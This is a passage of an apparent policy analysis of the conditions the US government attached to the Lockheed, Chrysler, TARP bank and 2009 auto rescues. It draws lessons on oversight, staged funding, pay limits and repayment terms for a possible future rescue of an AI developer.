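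On the morning of August 25, the board renewed a $30 million guaranteed loan to Lockheed. The board's chairman, Treasury Secretary William Simon, then went to the Senate to answer questions about the bribes. He said he would recommend stopping the aid if the payments continued, though that could bankrupt the company, according to Press' *Lockheed Warned* (1975). But when Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the banking committee, asked the board to announce this as its policy, Simon hedged and said only that the board would stop the bribery.

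Proxmire then asked GAO to find out who had received the money. The act entitled GAO to audit "all accounts, books, records, and transactions", but Lockheed refused to give details. It argued that naming the recipients could endanger $1.5 billion of foreign orders and therefore its ability to repay the loans, which the act was supposed to protect. It also quoted a 1972 letter in which GAO had described its audits as a review of decisions that might weaken repayment. Staats (1976), in *GAO Report on Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*, told the committee that GAO had a legal and contractual right to the records but no subpoena power.

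The SEC did have that power, and it obtained documents through a court order. The court barred it from passing them to almost anyone else without giving notice and waiting for a ruling on any objection. So although the SEC's chairman had a seat on the board, his agency could not freely share what it had found. By April 1977 a new chairman was staying out of the board's work altogether. He explained in a letter from the SEC (1977) to the Treasury that his lawyers had advised this because the agency was deciding how companies should disclose such payments.

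Simon defended the board's approach in February 1976, in testimony attached to the White House memo *Current Assessment of Lockheed's Financial Situation* (Porter and Albrecht, 1976). He said the board's main concern was repayment, and that it could judge Lockheed's ability to repay without knowing which officials or countries were involved.

Once others had exposed the bribes publicly, the board was able to change Lockheed's conduct fairly quickly. It told Lockheed to stop the payments, demanded changes to the company's new rules on sales agents, and required monthly certification that Lockheed was obeying two of them. It was also considering making any further bribe a default on the loan. GAO's *Implementation of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1977) concluded that the controls Lockheed had adopted in October 1975 gave reasonable assurance against more payments.

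The board also had a financial reason not to look for bribes, since a bribe that won an order made repayment more likely. Lockheed's foreign sales rose from $146 million in 1970 to $650 million a few years later, according to Time's *Lockheed's Defiance*. Lockheed maintained that the payments broke no US law, and Congress did not ban bribing foreign officials until December 1977, two months after the guarantee ended.

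Overseers mostly look for the problems they were appointed to find. A board of finance officials overseeing a loan to an AI developer would notice falling revenue within weeks. It might never ask whether the developer had skipped a safety test to release a profitable model sooner, because the early release would help repay the loan. For a safety condition to work, the law would have to make someone responsible for investigating safety and give them access to the developer's records, whether or not those records bear on repayment.

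Congress applied only part of this lesson in the Chrysler act. It let the new board inspect any company document, without the limits that had applied in the Lockheed rescue. It also ordered the board to investigate alleged misconduct by managers, but only if the misconduct affected Chrysler's ability to repay.

### What others had to give before Chrysler could borrow

Chrysler was in worse shape than Lockheed had been. Its share of the US car market fell from 16 percent in 1967 to 8.6 percent in 1980, partly because it was slow to build small cars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* (2008). It lost $1.1 billion in 1979. Lockheed's banks and customers were already prepared to help when it came to Congress, but Chrysler had no restructuring plan, so lawmakers wrote much of one into the law.

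U.S. Congress' *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* (1980) authorized up to $1.5 billion in guarantees. Before the board could commit any of it, Chrysler needed a financing plan that included at least $1.43 billion from other sources. Workers' concessions raised that amount to about $2.02 billion.

| Source | Minimum | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US banks and other creditors | $500 million | $400 million in new loans, $100 million in concessions on old debt |
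| Foreign banks and other creditors | $150 million | New loans |
| State and local governments | $250 million | Loans or other aid |
| Suppliers and dealers | $180 million | At least $50 million as long-term capital |
| Chrysler's own assets | $300 million | Sales of property and businesses |
| Buyers of new shares | $50 million | Cash |
| Unionized workers | $462.5 million | Lower pay and benefits over three years |
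| Other employees | $125 million | Lower pay and other concessions |

In most rescues, each bank wants the other banks to make the sacrifices so that it can collect its own debt in full from the company they saved. If the government lends first, every creditor can wait for the others to make concessions. The Chrysler act's precondition addressed this problem because a creditor that held out risked stopping the whole rescue and having to collect from a bankrupt company.

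The act also tried to prevent Chrysler from counting help it would have received anyway. Commitments and concessions had to go beyond what had been promised by October 17, 1979. Those from banks and suppliers had to be legally binding, but the board needed only adequate assurances of concessions from state, local and other governments. Dividends that Chrysler postponed did not count. The board could move amounts between the first six rows of the table as long as they still added up to $1.43 billion, so one group could not block the rescue by refusing to contribute its share.

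The $1.43 billion total still overstates the sacrifice, because at least $900 million of it was to come from new loans, asset sales and new shares, for which lenders and buyers would get something in return. The United Auto Workers, the main union, had already agreed in October 1979 to $203 million of the cuts the act demanded from unionized workers, so Congress added about $260 million to their share.

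### Releasing the money in stages

The board approved a commitment of up to $1.5 billion on May 10, 1980, four months after President Carter signed the act. The first guarantee was for $500 million, according to the catalogue entry for the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs' *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act* (1980). Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion in all, in three stages, two in 1980 and one in 1981.

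At each stage, the board had to find that Chrysler was following its operating and financing plans and that those plans were still realistic. It then had to send Congress a written report at least 15 days before issuing the guarantee. The amount of guaranteed debt could never exceed the value of the help and concessions that Chrysler had received. For example, if Chrysler had received $700 million and already owed $500 million in guaranteed loans, the board could guarantee only another $200 million. A bank's promise was enough to open negotiations, but it did not count toward this limit until the bank had fulfilled it.

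Chrysler's workers and creditors gave up more than the act had first required. In January 1981, shortly before the third stage, the union accepted further cuts that saved more than $600 million over two years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust* (1983). Creditors accepted 30 cents on the dollar for more than $600 million of debt, a loss of at least $420 million. They also exchanged nearly $700 million more of debt for preferred shares that paid no dividends. Both groups might have made some of these concessions anyway to avoid a bankruptcy, but they had another reason to make them because the board could withhold the next guarantee.

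Refusing the next payment is also a more believable threat than demanding repayment of the whole loan. The act allowed the board to demand full repayment if Chrysler sold an asset worth more than $5 million and the board judged that the sale endangered repayment, or if Chrysler entered a contract of $10 million or more that the board could not approve. Such a demand could have bankrupted the company. With staged release, the board could hold back a few hundred million dollars until Chrysler fixed the problem.

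Releasing money in stages still works only if officials are willing to withhold it. Lockheed's lenders also had to notify the government's loan guarantee board before each new advance, and Lockheed had to explain how it would spend the money. The renewal on August 25, 1975 gave the board an obvious chance to hold back $30 million while it investigated the bribes, but the board didn't do so.

### Fuel-efficient cars, employee shares and the union's seat

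Before the board could commit any money, Chrysler also had to produce a plan for saving energy. Its operating plan had to include steps to reduce the country's dependence on oil, and the board checked compliance at each stage. But the act set no mileage target and named no car, so Chrysler needed only a plan that satisfied the board. That helps explain GAO's complaint that the act did nothing to protect the K-car. The board's voting members were the Treasury secretary, the Federal Reserve chairman and the head of GAO. The transportation secretary had no vote.

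The financial terms may also have made it harder for Chrysler to improve its cars. The company cut its research and development spending from $358 million in 1979 to $307 million in 1982, a much larger cut after inflation. After the third stage in 1981, the board could withhold only the last $300 million, and only if Chrysler wanted it. The act's closest provision to a safety condition ordered a study of whether Chrysler could build a car like the government's experimental safety vehicles, but didn't require the company to build one.

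The employee share plan was much more specific. Chrysler had to put at least $162.5 million of new stock into a trust for its workers over four years, with at least a quarter of that amount due each year. The plan had to cover at least 90 percent of eligible employees and generally give each of them an equal amount. The board could not guarantee any loans until Chrysler agreed to these terms in writing. Workers as a group received about 28 cents in shares for every dollar of concessions the act required from them.

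Chrysler also gave a board seat to Douglas Fraser, the union's president, who took it in May 1980. The act didn't require this, but the company and the union had agreed to it in their 1979 contract talks. Fraser's successor as union president held the seat until 1991, eight years after Chrysler repaid its guaranteed loans. A board seat can therefore remain after a covenant has ended, although the other directors can outvote whoever holds it.

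### Which terms held

The concessions held partly because the board could check them before releasing money. The dividend ban, which lasted until Chrysler repaid the loans in the summer of 1983, was easy to enforce because the company would have struggled to hide payments to its shareholders.

The government could keep Chrysler's warrants because it already owned them. They gave it the right to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each, and by 1983 the share price had risen far above that. Chrysler publicly asked for the warrants back, calling the government's potential profit "usury". It also asked for the annual guarantee fee to be cut from 1 percent to the legal minimum of half a percent. According to Ate Up With Motor's *Falling Empires Part 2*, Treasury Secretary Donald Regan decided to auction the warrants instead, and Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, appealed to President Reagan without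 success. Chrysler had to outbid other buyers and paid $311 million, or about $21.60 per warrant.

Whether the fee and warrants covered the government's risk depends on the interest rate Chrysler would have paid without the guarantee. In early 1980 it borrowed at 10.35 percent with the government's backing, while Ford, a stronger company, paid about 14.5 percent without it. If Chrysler had owed the full $1.2 billion for three years, the fee and warrants would have covered the risk as long as private lenders would have charged no more than about 20 percent. They might have charged more or refused to lend at all.

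The executives' pay cuts were much weaker. In 1979 Chrysler had announced cuts of 2 to 10 percent for its executives and a one-dollar salary for Iacocca, but the act did not cap their pay. Chrysler ended the cuts in 1981, a year in which it lost nearly $500 million, and repaid executives about two-thirds of what they had given up, according to the Heritage Foundation. By then the company had drawn its last guaranteed loan.

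Jobs fared worst, although protecting them was the main argument for the rescue. The act required Chrysler to cut its labor costs but didn't limit layoffs.

### Whether bankruptcy would have done as well

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that Chrysler effectively went bankrupt. Its creditors took heavy losses, and by mid-1983 it had cut about 62,600 jobs. Proxmire said that a real bankruptcy would probably not have caused more layoffs. On this view, the rescue mainly benefited shareholders and exposed taxpayers to an unnecessary risk.

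Most of the people GAO interviewed thought a bankrupt Chrysler would almost certainly have closed. Drivers would have hesitated to buy a car from a company that might not exist to honor the warranty, and without sales it could not have reorganized. Some suppliers would probably have failed while waiting years for a court to settle their claims. If this is right, the fair comparison is between losing about half the jobs and losing nearly all of them. But some of the lost jobs would have reappeared at Ford and General Motors. Chrysler's market share rose from 7 to 9 percent between 1980 and 1981 while the share of the other American carmakers fell from 65 to 62 percent, so its rivals probably lost some jobs because it survived.

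It is hard to tell how much the guarantee and its conditions contributed to Chrysler's recovery, because the government also helped the company in another way. In May 1981, under pressure from the Reagan administration, Japan announced limits on its car exports to the United States. These limits were a covert rescue in Block's sense.

The argument about warranties is weaker for an AI developer. A car buyer expects years of repairs and spare parts, while many of a developer's customers pay monthly and can keep using its models during a bankruptcy as long as the computers stay on. But they can also leave more easily if they expect the service to stop. Officials deciding whether to rescue a developer would need to know how many of its customers would stay through a reorganization and whether its cloud suppliers would keep serving it.

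## Stopping recipients from leaving early: the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009

Congress passed separate laws to rescue Lockheed and Chrysler. In October 2008 it had to help much of the banking system within weeks, so it gave the Treasury up to $700 billion and let officials write most of the terms. A bank that disliked its terms could end them by repaying, and 11 of the 17 largest banks in the program had repaid by the end of 2009.

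### The switch from buying assets to buying shares

Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to buy banks' troubled mortgage investments, but nobody could agree on what the investments were worth. Selling them at market prices would have forced banks to record losses that some could not survive, and selling them at higher prices would have shifted the losses to taxpayers. Buying shares in the banks was quicker and added directly to their capital, which absorbs losses. The law let the Treasury buy any financial instrument it considered necessary for financial stability, so Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson could switch to buying shares without a new vote.

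On October 13, ten days after the law passed, nine large institutions agreed to take $125 billion, according to SIGTARP's *Exiting TARP* (2011). SIGTARP is the Special Inspector General for TARP, a watchdog that Congress set up under the same law. The nine had little choice. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, note that officials pressured the largest banks to take part. The next day the Treasury opened the program to any bank that regulators judged healthy, and it eventually put $204.9 billion into 707 institutions on much the same terms:

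- The Treasury received preferred shares, which paid a dividend of 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that.
- It also received warrants, usually for common shares worth 15 percent of its investment.
- For three years, a bank needed the Treasury's consent to raise its common dividend or buy back its shares.
- Banks had to avoid pay plans that rewarded senior executives for excessive risks, recover bonuses based on false accounts, and limit severance payments.
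- A bank could not repay for three years unless it first sold new shares worth at least a quarter of the Treasury's investment.

The contract also let the Treasury change any term if a later federal law required it. Banks that signed in October therefore had no protection against stricter pay rules, and some told SIGTARP they feared new rules would apply retroactively.

The Treasury said it wanted banks to lend more, but the contracts contained no enforceable duty to lend and did not require banks to report how they used the money. Officials argued that such reports would mean little, because a bank that adds $10 billion to a pool of $500 billion cannot say which loans the new money paid for. But when the watchdog asked recipients in early 2009, most could describe what they had done with it.

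The evidence on lending is mixed. Among banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, those in the program cut their lending by about 12 percent and the others by about 6 percent. Weaker banks may have been more likely to take the money, so the difference does not show that the money reduced lending. *Did Bank Borrowers Benefit from the TARP Program* found that companies borrowing from banks in the program, including new customers, got better loan terms. A reporting requirement would have helped Congress see much sooner whether the program was working.

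### Light terms and the fear of looking weak

Officials kept the terms light partly to attract healthy banks. If only weak banks took the money, depositors and lenders would know which banks to run from. The Treasury hoped to hide the weak banks among the strong by bringing in all nine large institutions at once, on the same terms.

Offering weak and strong banks the same terms limits what a government can ask for. Suppose the money is worth $8 billion to a weak bank and $1 billion to a strong one, compared with what each could do without it. Terms that both will accept can cost no more than $1 billion, so the weak bank keeps $7 billion of benefit that the government might have bargained over. The same would happen if a government offered identical loans to five AI developers to avoid singling out the one in trouble. The safety conditions could be no stricter than the healthiest developer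 would accept.

The program did not hide which banks were weak for long. Citigroup was one of the nine supposedly healthy institutions, but by late November 2008 it was close to failure and needed another $20 billion, plus a guarantee against some of the losses on $306 billion of its assets. By early 2009, recipients were complaining that participating in the program carried a stigma anyway.

*Assessing TARP* (Bayazitova and Shivdasani, 2012) found that strong banks opted out and that the government's investment did little to convince markets that a bank was sound. The stress tests that regulators ran in spring 2009 did much more. Regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest institutions would lose in a severe recession and published the results. This suggests that a government can calm a market by showing which firms are sound, which would leave it free to set stricter terms for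 the others. But the Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that failed the test and could not raise money privately, and without that promise the results might have caused a panic.

### Tighter pay rules and an easier exit

In January 2009 the public learned that Wall Street firms, including several in the program, had paid billions of dollars in bonuses for 2008. Congress responded in the economic stimulus law of February 17. The law restricted bonuses for between one and 25 of a bank's employees, depending on how much the bank had received. Their bonuses had to be in shares, could make up no more than a third of their pay, and could not be fully cashed in until the bank repaid the government.

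The same law removed the main obstacles to leaving the program. It required the Treasury, after consulting the bank's regulator, to accept repayment from any recipient without a waiting period, whether or not the bank had replaced the money from another source. The new pay limits applied only while a bank still owed money, which gave banks a reason to leave.

Bank regulators restored one of those obstacles. The Federal Reserve announced that a large bank could repay only if it had enough capital to pass the stress test, could borrow without a government guarantee, and had sold new common stock. Nine of the stress-tested banks met these requirements, after selling $28.8 billion of new stock in total, and repaid $66.7 billion on June 17, 2009. Northern Trust, a smaller institution, repaid the same day, bringing total repayments to about $68 billion.

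The Fed could do this because it supervises banks whether or not the Treasury owns shares in them. It had no similar reason to keep the pay limits, which ended when a bank repaid. Safety conditions on an AI developer would be more like the pay limits, because no federal agency has the same routine power to examine a developer and order changes.

Under pressure, regulators relaxed even the capital requirement. In November the Fed told the eight large banks still in the program that they could repay quickly if they sold at least $1 of new common stock for every $2 they repaid. Bank of America owed $45 billion, so it needed to sell $22.5 billion of stock. It sent regulators 11 proposals in four weeks, all short of that amount, and they let it leave after it sold $19.3 billion. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citigroup all repaid in December, but only Citigroup met the standard.

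The FDIC resisted these concessions hardest, because its deposit insurance fund would have had to pay if a bank left the rescue while too weak and then failed. Its chairman, Sheila Bair, called the asset sales and employee shares that banks offered in place of new stock "gimmicks". The Treasury wanted to end the government's ownership quickly, and at one point urged Wells Fargo to speed up its exit. A government that wants to hold a developer to safety terms should therefore expect its own finance ministry to favor an early exit, and would need to give another agency a say in the decision.

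### Whether the pay limits drove banks out

Bankers often said they hurried to leave because of the pay rules. A former Bank of America executive told the watchdog that the company did everything it could to escape the rules, although others there described pay as one factor among many. Executives have a reason to put their own pay ahead of cheap government money, because the money mostly benefits shareholders and the pay limits apply to the people who decide whether to keep it.

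Statistical evidence for this explanation is weaker than the interviews suggest. Fifty-two listed banks left the program in 2009. *Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) found that banks with highly paid chief executives in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. But larger banks with better profits, more capital and fewer bad loans were also more likely to leave, and such banks tend to pay their chief executives more. The finding on pay also changed between drafts, so it shouldn't carry much weight alone. An earlier abstract of the paper, on the web page *Research on Bank Bailouts*, reported that the link with pay disappeared after accounting for other differences between banks.

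Bayazitova and Shivdasani concluded more firmly that worries about pay led banks both to refuse the money and to leave early. Other factors also influenced when banks left. In a sample of 202 listed banks, *The Cohabitation of Institutional Investors with The Government* found that banks with more shares held by large investment institutions repaid sooner. Those investors may have pushed for repayment, or they may have preferred banks that were strong enough to repay.

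The best evidence on refusals comes from a study by Cadman, Carter and Lynch, summarized by Boston College (2012). Of 263 listed banks that the Treasury had approved, 35 turned the money down, and these banks tended to have higher-paid chief executives. Afterwards they lent as much as the banks that accepted and were just as strong financially. In these cases the pay limits may have saved public money by discouraging banks that didn't need help. But each strong bank that refuses also makes the banks that accept look weaker, which supports the argument for light terms.

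The pay limits probably led banks to leave the rescue program sooner, but only banks that already had the money to repay could do so. A rescued AI developer would face a similar choice about whether to repay early if its revenue recovered or it found a new investor.

### Safer ratios and riskier loans

Light terms also left banks free to take more risk. Duchin and Sosyura's *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* compared approved and unapproved applicants for government help. The approved banks then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, but their official capital ratios improved.

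This was possible because the capital rules sorted assets into broad classes. A bank needed about $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a solid company paying 5 percent interest, and the same amount for an equal loan to a shaky company paying 9 percent. A bank that switched from the first kind of loan to the second could earn more and become more likely to fail without any change in its capital ratio.

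Approved banks might already have differed from rejected ones, so Duchin and Sosyura used the political connections that banks had because of their location. These made approval more likely but should not otherwise have affected which loans a bank made. The result held up, which makes it more convincing than a simple comparison of the two groups. A developer under safety conditions could behave similarly, doing well on the tests its contract names while taking more risk in areas the contract leaves out.

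One of the program's terms does seem to have improved banks' behavior. If a bank missed six dividend payments, the Treasury could appoint directors to its board. *The Carrot and the Stick* found that many banks missed up to five payments but far fewer missed a sixth. Banks where the Treasury appointed directors performed better and paid their chief executives less. The penalty worked because it was specific, managers disliked it, and it did not force the government to put the bank out of business. But it allowed five missed payments before anything happened, and a contract with an AI developer that allowed five late incident reports would be much too lenient.

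### The pay overseer

Seven companies received what the Treasury called exceptional assistance: the insurer AIG, Bank of America, Citigroup, General Motors, Chrysler, and the two carmakers' lending companies. In June 2009 the Treasury appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to oversee pay at these companies. According to the Treasury's *Executive Compensation Program Overview*, he had "sole power and authority" to approve pay for the 25 highest-paid people at each one.

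Under Feinberg's guidelines, total pay should generally be no higher than the median for similar jobs elsewhere, and cash salaries should stay below $500,000 unless the company showed good cause. Most of the remaining pay would come in shares that executives could sell only over several years, so that they would lose money if the company did badly.

The first round of cuts reduced total pay for the top 25 by an average of 54.8 percent from 2008 to 2009, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011). The Treasury preferred to cite the fall in cash pay, which was more than 90 percent, as Banker & Tradesman's *TARP Pay Czar Pressured On Executive Pay* reported. Total pay fell less than cash pay because Feinberg replaced much of the cash with shares.

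Feinberg then allowed many exceptions. *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012), by the watchdog SIGTARP, counted 49 people with approved packages of $5 million or more between 2009 and 2011. AIG's chief executive received a $10.5 million package each year, including $3 million in cash. The number of people with cash salaries above $500,000 rose from 10 in 2009 to 22 in 2010, although two of the seven companies had left by then. Feinberg's office did not write down how it applied its guidelines until after the first decisions, and it never properly defined "good cause".

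Feinberg told the watchdog that companies constantly warned him their executives would quit. Treasury officials reminded him how much money AIG owed and urged him to be careful. He said nobody overruled him, but he understood that his most important task was to get the companies to repay. The board that oversaw Lockheed had the same priority when it overlooked the bribes. Feinberg had a more specific job, limiting pay, but he still gave way when a company argued that high pay would help it repay.

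It is hard to know whether the threats to quit were serious. At the five companies that remained under Feinberg's control, 85 percent of the executives whose pay he set in 2009 were still there in 2010. The watchdog objected that this figure excludes people who left before his first decisions. By then, only 13 of AIG's top 25 remained. The high retention rate might mean that the threats were empty, or that executives stayed because he had given them what they wanted.

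Oversight became looser under his successor, Patricia Geoghegan. In 2012 she approved all 18 raises that AIG, General Motors and Ally (formerly General Motors' lending company) requested, according to SIGTARP's *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013). About 63 percent of the executives she oversaw received more than the median for their jobs. One raise, of $200,000, went to an employee of an Ally subsidiary that filed for bankruptcy weeks later. The Treasury replied that average pay at AIG was at the 48th percentile, DS News reported. Both claims can be true, because some executives can be paid above the median even when their company's average is below it. The Treasury did not agree to adopt any of SIGTARP's recommendations.

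The new rules mostly did not apply to pay that had already been promised or paid. The February 2009 law exempted bonuses promised in contracts signed by February 11. In March AIG paid $168 million to about 400 employees of the unit whose losses had helped make its rescue necessary. Congress also told the Treasury to seek the return of earlier payments that were "contrary to the public interest". Feinberg criticized $1.7 billion of payments but decided that none met that description, so he did not try to recover any of it.

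The pay limits had little effect after companies left the rescue program. While Feinberg oversaw pay at Bank of America, its top 25 employees received $19.3 million in long-term restricted shares. After the bank repaid the government, four of its executives received long-term awards worth $35.7 million.

### What early repayment earned for taxpayers

Timothy Geithner, who succeeded Paulson as Treasury secretary, defended early repayment as part of a strategy to make banks raise private money while they could. By the end of August 2011 the bank program had recovered $183.3 billion of its original investment and earned another $25.6 billion from dividends, warrants and share sales. The total was $4 billion more than the Treasury had put in. Common stock, the form of capital that best absorbs losses, also rose at the nine banks that left in June 2009, from a projected 6.6 percent of risk-weighted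 assets to 7.9 percent, although their broader capital ratio fell.

Taxpayers can make a profit on a rescue and still get less than a fair price. A Cato Institute analysis defines a fair return as what a private investor would have demanded for the same securities at the same time. In September 2008 Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, bought $5 billion of preferred shares in Goldman Sachs that paid 10 percent. A few weeks later the Treasury put $10 billion into Goldman at 5 percent, which earned it $500 million a year less in dividends than Buffett's rate would have. Buffett also received warrants for far more stock per dollar invested. Some of the difference is justified because Goldman was safer once the government had stepped in, but the government's own money was part of what made it safer.

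The Treasury also sold many of its warrants cheaply. Banks that left could negotiate to buy back the warrants on their stock, and the Congressional Oversight Panel estimated that the first 11 to do so paid 66 percent of fair value. By comparison, *Research on Bank Bailouts* estimates that the 1983 auction of Chrysler's warrants brought in about 91 percent of their theoretical value. The Treasury later auctioned some bank warrants as well, and the prices it received improved over time.

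Early repayment was still a reasonable goal for a program meant to steady the banks and recover public money, but it would be a much worse measure of success for a rescue also meant to make AI systems safer.

### Drafting faults to look for in a later rescue

Several of these problems would be visible in the text of a bill or contract before any money moved. A reader of an AI rescue should look for the following:

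- Repayment ends every condition at once. The safety duties should have their own end date, even if the limits on dividends and pay stop when the developer repays.
- The law says that officials "shall" accept repayment. If it says "may", or requires a safety agency's approval first, officials can refuse until the developer has finished the work it promised.
- Existing contracts are exempt. For a developer, the equivalent would be an exemption for models it has already trained, which could be the only ones the public uses for months.
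- The law names a goal but requires nobody to report on it. TARP's office for checking pay rules at hundreds of other recipients published no documents at all in its first years, so outsiders could not tell how well it was doing its job.
- One official must both enforce a condition and protect repayment, with no instruction about which comes first. A vague exception such as "good cause" makes this worse, because the company can always argue that an exception will help it repay.

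## Using ownership and bankruptcy to change a company: General Motors and Chrysler in 2009

The Treasury rescued General Motors (GM) and Chrysler with money from TARP, but it treated the carmakers much more harshly than the banks. It rejected their business plans, removed GM's chief executive, took both companies through bankruptcy and became GM's majority owner. It used this power mainly to make the companies profitable. During the more than four years that the government owned GM shares, GM did not recall cars with a defect that investigators later linked to 124 deaths.

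### From a failed bill to two quick bankruptcies

By December 2008 both companies were running out of cash. On December 10 the House passed a bill to lend them $14 billion, but the next day supporters in the Senate won only 52 of the 60 votes they needed to proceed. An early draft of the bill, which emptywheel's *The Draft Plan* (2008) quotes, would have barred any carmaker that took the money from challenging state greenhouse gas laws in court or paying anyone else to do so.

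On December 19 President Bush offered GM $13.4 billion and Chrysler $4 billion from TARP instead. GM had to submit a plan for long-term viability by February 17. If the president rejected the plan, the loan would come due in 30 days and force GM into bankruptcy, according to *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016), a ruling about GM by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court.

President Obama's auto task force rejected both companies' plans on March 30, 2009. GM had assumed that its market share would shrink by 0.3 percent a year, although it had been shrinking by 0.7 percent, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009). The Treasury asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign and gave the company 60 days to write a tougher plan, according to Nygaard's *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module B*. Chrysler got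 30 days to agree on an alliance with its only willing partner, the Italian carmaker Fiat.

Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30, after some of its secured lenders refused the Treasury's offer of $2 billion for $6.9 billion of debt. GM filed on June 1. Both used Section 363 of the bankruptcy code, which lets a company sell its assets without waiting for creditors to vote on a full reorganization. The government set up a new company to buy GM's main brands and factories, and paid mostly by canceling about $42 billion of old GM's debts to the Treasury. Old GM kept most of its other debts. The new GM was in business 40 days after the filing, and the new Chrysler took 42.

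The quick bankruptcies gave officials a threat they could carry out. The White House estimated that a collapse of the carmakers would eliminate about 1.1 million jobs, so few people would have believed a threat to let them collapse. A bankruptcy that the government paid for and controlled would hurt shareholders, lenders and managers while the factories kept running. Officials could use the same threat against a failing AI developer if Congress had provided money to run the company during bankruptcy. But the threat would be weaker because the developer's engineers could find other jobs before even a 40-day bankruptcy ended.

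Some creditors thought the government had abused its position. The Indiana pension funds that challenged the use of bank rescue money also objected that Chrysler's secured lenders were getting 29 cents on the dollar, while a health trust for retired union members, which had no collateral, got most of the new company. The courts let the sale proceed. Ninety-two percent of the other secured lenders had not opposed it, though some of the largest were banks that had taken TARP money. *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies*, a critical book chapter, argues that ordinary bankruptcy, perhaps with less intrusive help, might well have saved both companies. This seems doubtful for GM, which needed about $30 billion to get through bankruptcy when credit markets had frozen.

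### Who owned the new companies and what the rescue cost

| Owner | New GM | New Chrysler at first | New Chrysler if Fiat met every milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | 60.8% | 9.8% | 8% |
| Canada and Ontario | 11.7% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Union retirees' health trust | 17.5% | 67.7% | 55% |
| Fiat | None | 20% | 35% |
| Old GM's unsecured creditors | 10% | None | None |

The Treasury put about $80 billion into the auto industry, including help for the carmakers' lending companies and parts suppliers, and eventually recovered about $70 billion. GM received about $50 billion. The Treasury sold its last Chrysler shares in July 2011 and its last GM shares on December 9, 2013. Nygaard puts the loss on GM at $10.5 billion, or $11.3 billion by another count.

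Part of that loss came from the government's wish to end its ownership quickly. When GM sold shares to the public in November 2010, the Treasury sold 40 percent of its stake at 26 percent below its break-even price, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011).

### Terms on pay, spending and domestic production

The December 2008 loans required both companies to sell their private aircraft and barred bonuses to certain executives unless the government approved them.

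The companies also made promises about where they would build cars. GM agreed to use its best efforts to keep US production at or above 90 percent of the level in its business plan. Chrysler agreed either to build at least 40 percent as many cars in the United States as it sold there, or to keep US production at or above 90 percent of its 2008 level.

GM's promise lasted until the end of 2014 unless the Treasury first recovered its whole investment, so the promise stayed in force after GM repaid its loan in April 2010. In this respect it was better designed than the banks' pay limits. But it was loosely worded, so GM could build less if changed business conditions made the target uneconomic.

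These promises fit awkwardly with the government's stated policy. Ron Bloom, who led the Treasury's auto team from July 2009, told the Congressional Oversight Panel that using the carmakers to pursue broader policy, for example by requiring them to build more cars in the United States, was inconsistent with the government's goals. The promises may have been acceptable because they mostly held the companies to their own plans.

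### Shares as a reward for performance

Fiat paid no cash for its first 20 percent of Chrysler. It contributed small-car technology and access to some foreign markets, according to FEE, a free-market think tank. Fiat could then earn another 15 percent in three steps of 5 percent. To earn all three, it had to start building a fuel-efficient engine in the United States, increase Chrysler's sales abroad, and commit Chrysler to building a car in the United States that got 40 miles per gallon.

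Each step reduced the other owners' stakes in proportion to their size. If Fiat met every milestone, the Treasury's stake would fall by less than two percentage points, while the retirees' health trust would give up more than 12. Judging by what Fiat paid for the Treasury's remaining shares in July 2011, each step was worth roughly $400 million.

Fiat got fewer shares if it missed any of the milestones, so the government did not have to threaten Chrysler with closure to enforce them. The arrangement also kept working after the Treasury sold its stake. Fiat met the fuel-economy milestone six months later, in January 2012.

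The incentive was still limited by how fuel economy was measured. The 40 miles per gallon was a laboratory figure, before regulators' adjustment for real driving, so the car's window sticker showed a lower number. Fiat also specialized in small cars and might have built something similar without the reward.

A government could reserve shares in a rescued AI developer for a new investor or its managers, and release them once outside inspectors confirm that the company has met a security standard. This works best for achievements that someone can check. Awarding shares for a low number of reported incidents would be a mistake, because the recipients could earn them by hiding incidents.

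### Whether the fuel-economy agreement was a condition

In May 2009, between the two bankruptcy filings, Obama announced that new cars and light trucks would have to average 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. That was about the level previously required for 2020, according to Yandle in *America’s New Fuel Economy Cartel*. GM and Chrysler supported the plan while they depended on government money, so their support looks like something they gave in return for the rescue. Oil Change International's *Obama's Political Fudge on Fuel Standards*, written at the time, argued that the carmakers' troubles had severely weakened their negotiating position.

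But the agreement was not a condition of the rescue. Ford, Toyota and Honda also supported the plan, though they took no TARP money. Freeman (2011), in *The Obama Administration's National Auto Policy*, attributes the deal to the combination of a new administration, the industry's crisis, a Supreme Court decision, and exhaustion after 30 years of fighting over fuel economy. The 2007 court decision mattered because it confirmed that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases from cars. Carmakers therefore expected new rules in any case, and preferred one national program to separate state limits. Freeman worked on the policy in the White House, so she may be generous to the negotiators, but the support of companies outside the rescue fits her account.

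The rescue probably made the agreement easier to reach, since two of the industry's largest companies could hardly lead the opposition while asking for billions of dollars. The carmakers also agreed to end their lawsuits against state limits, as the draft bill of December 2008 would have required. Some campaigners had wanted more. In October 2008 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, opposed any further aid without large improvements in fuel economy, emissions and safety, including an average of 40 miles per gallon by 2015.

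Because the new standard was a regulation, it also bound the healthy carmakers and stayed in force after the Treasury sold its shares. A government could likewise use an AI rescue as an occasion to pass safety rules for every developer. In 2009, however, the agencies already had the legal power to write the rules, while for AI Congress would probably have to pass a new law first.

### The ignition-switch defect

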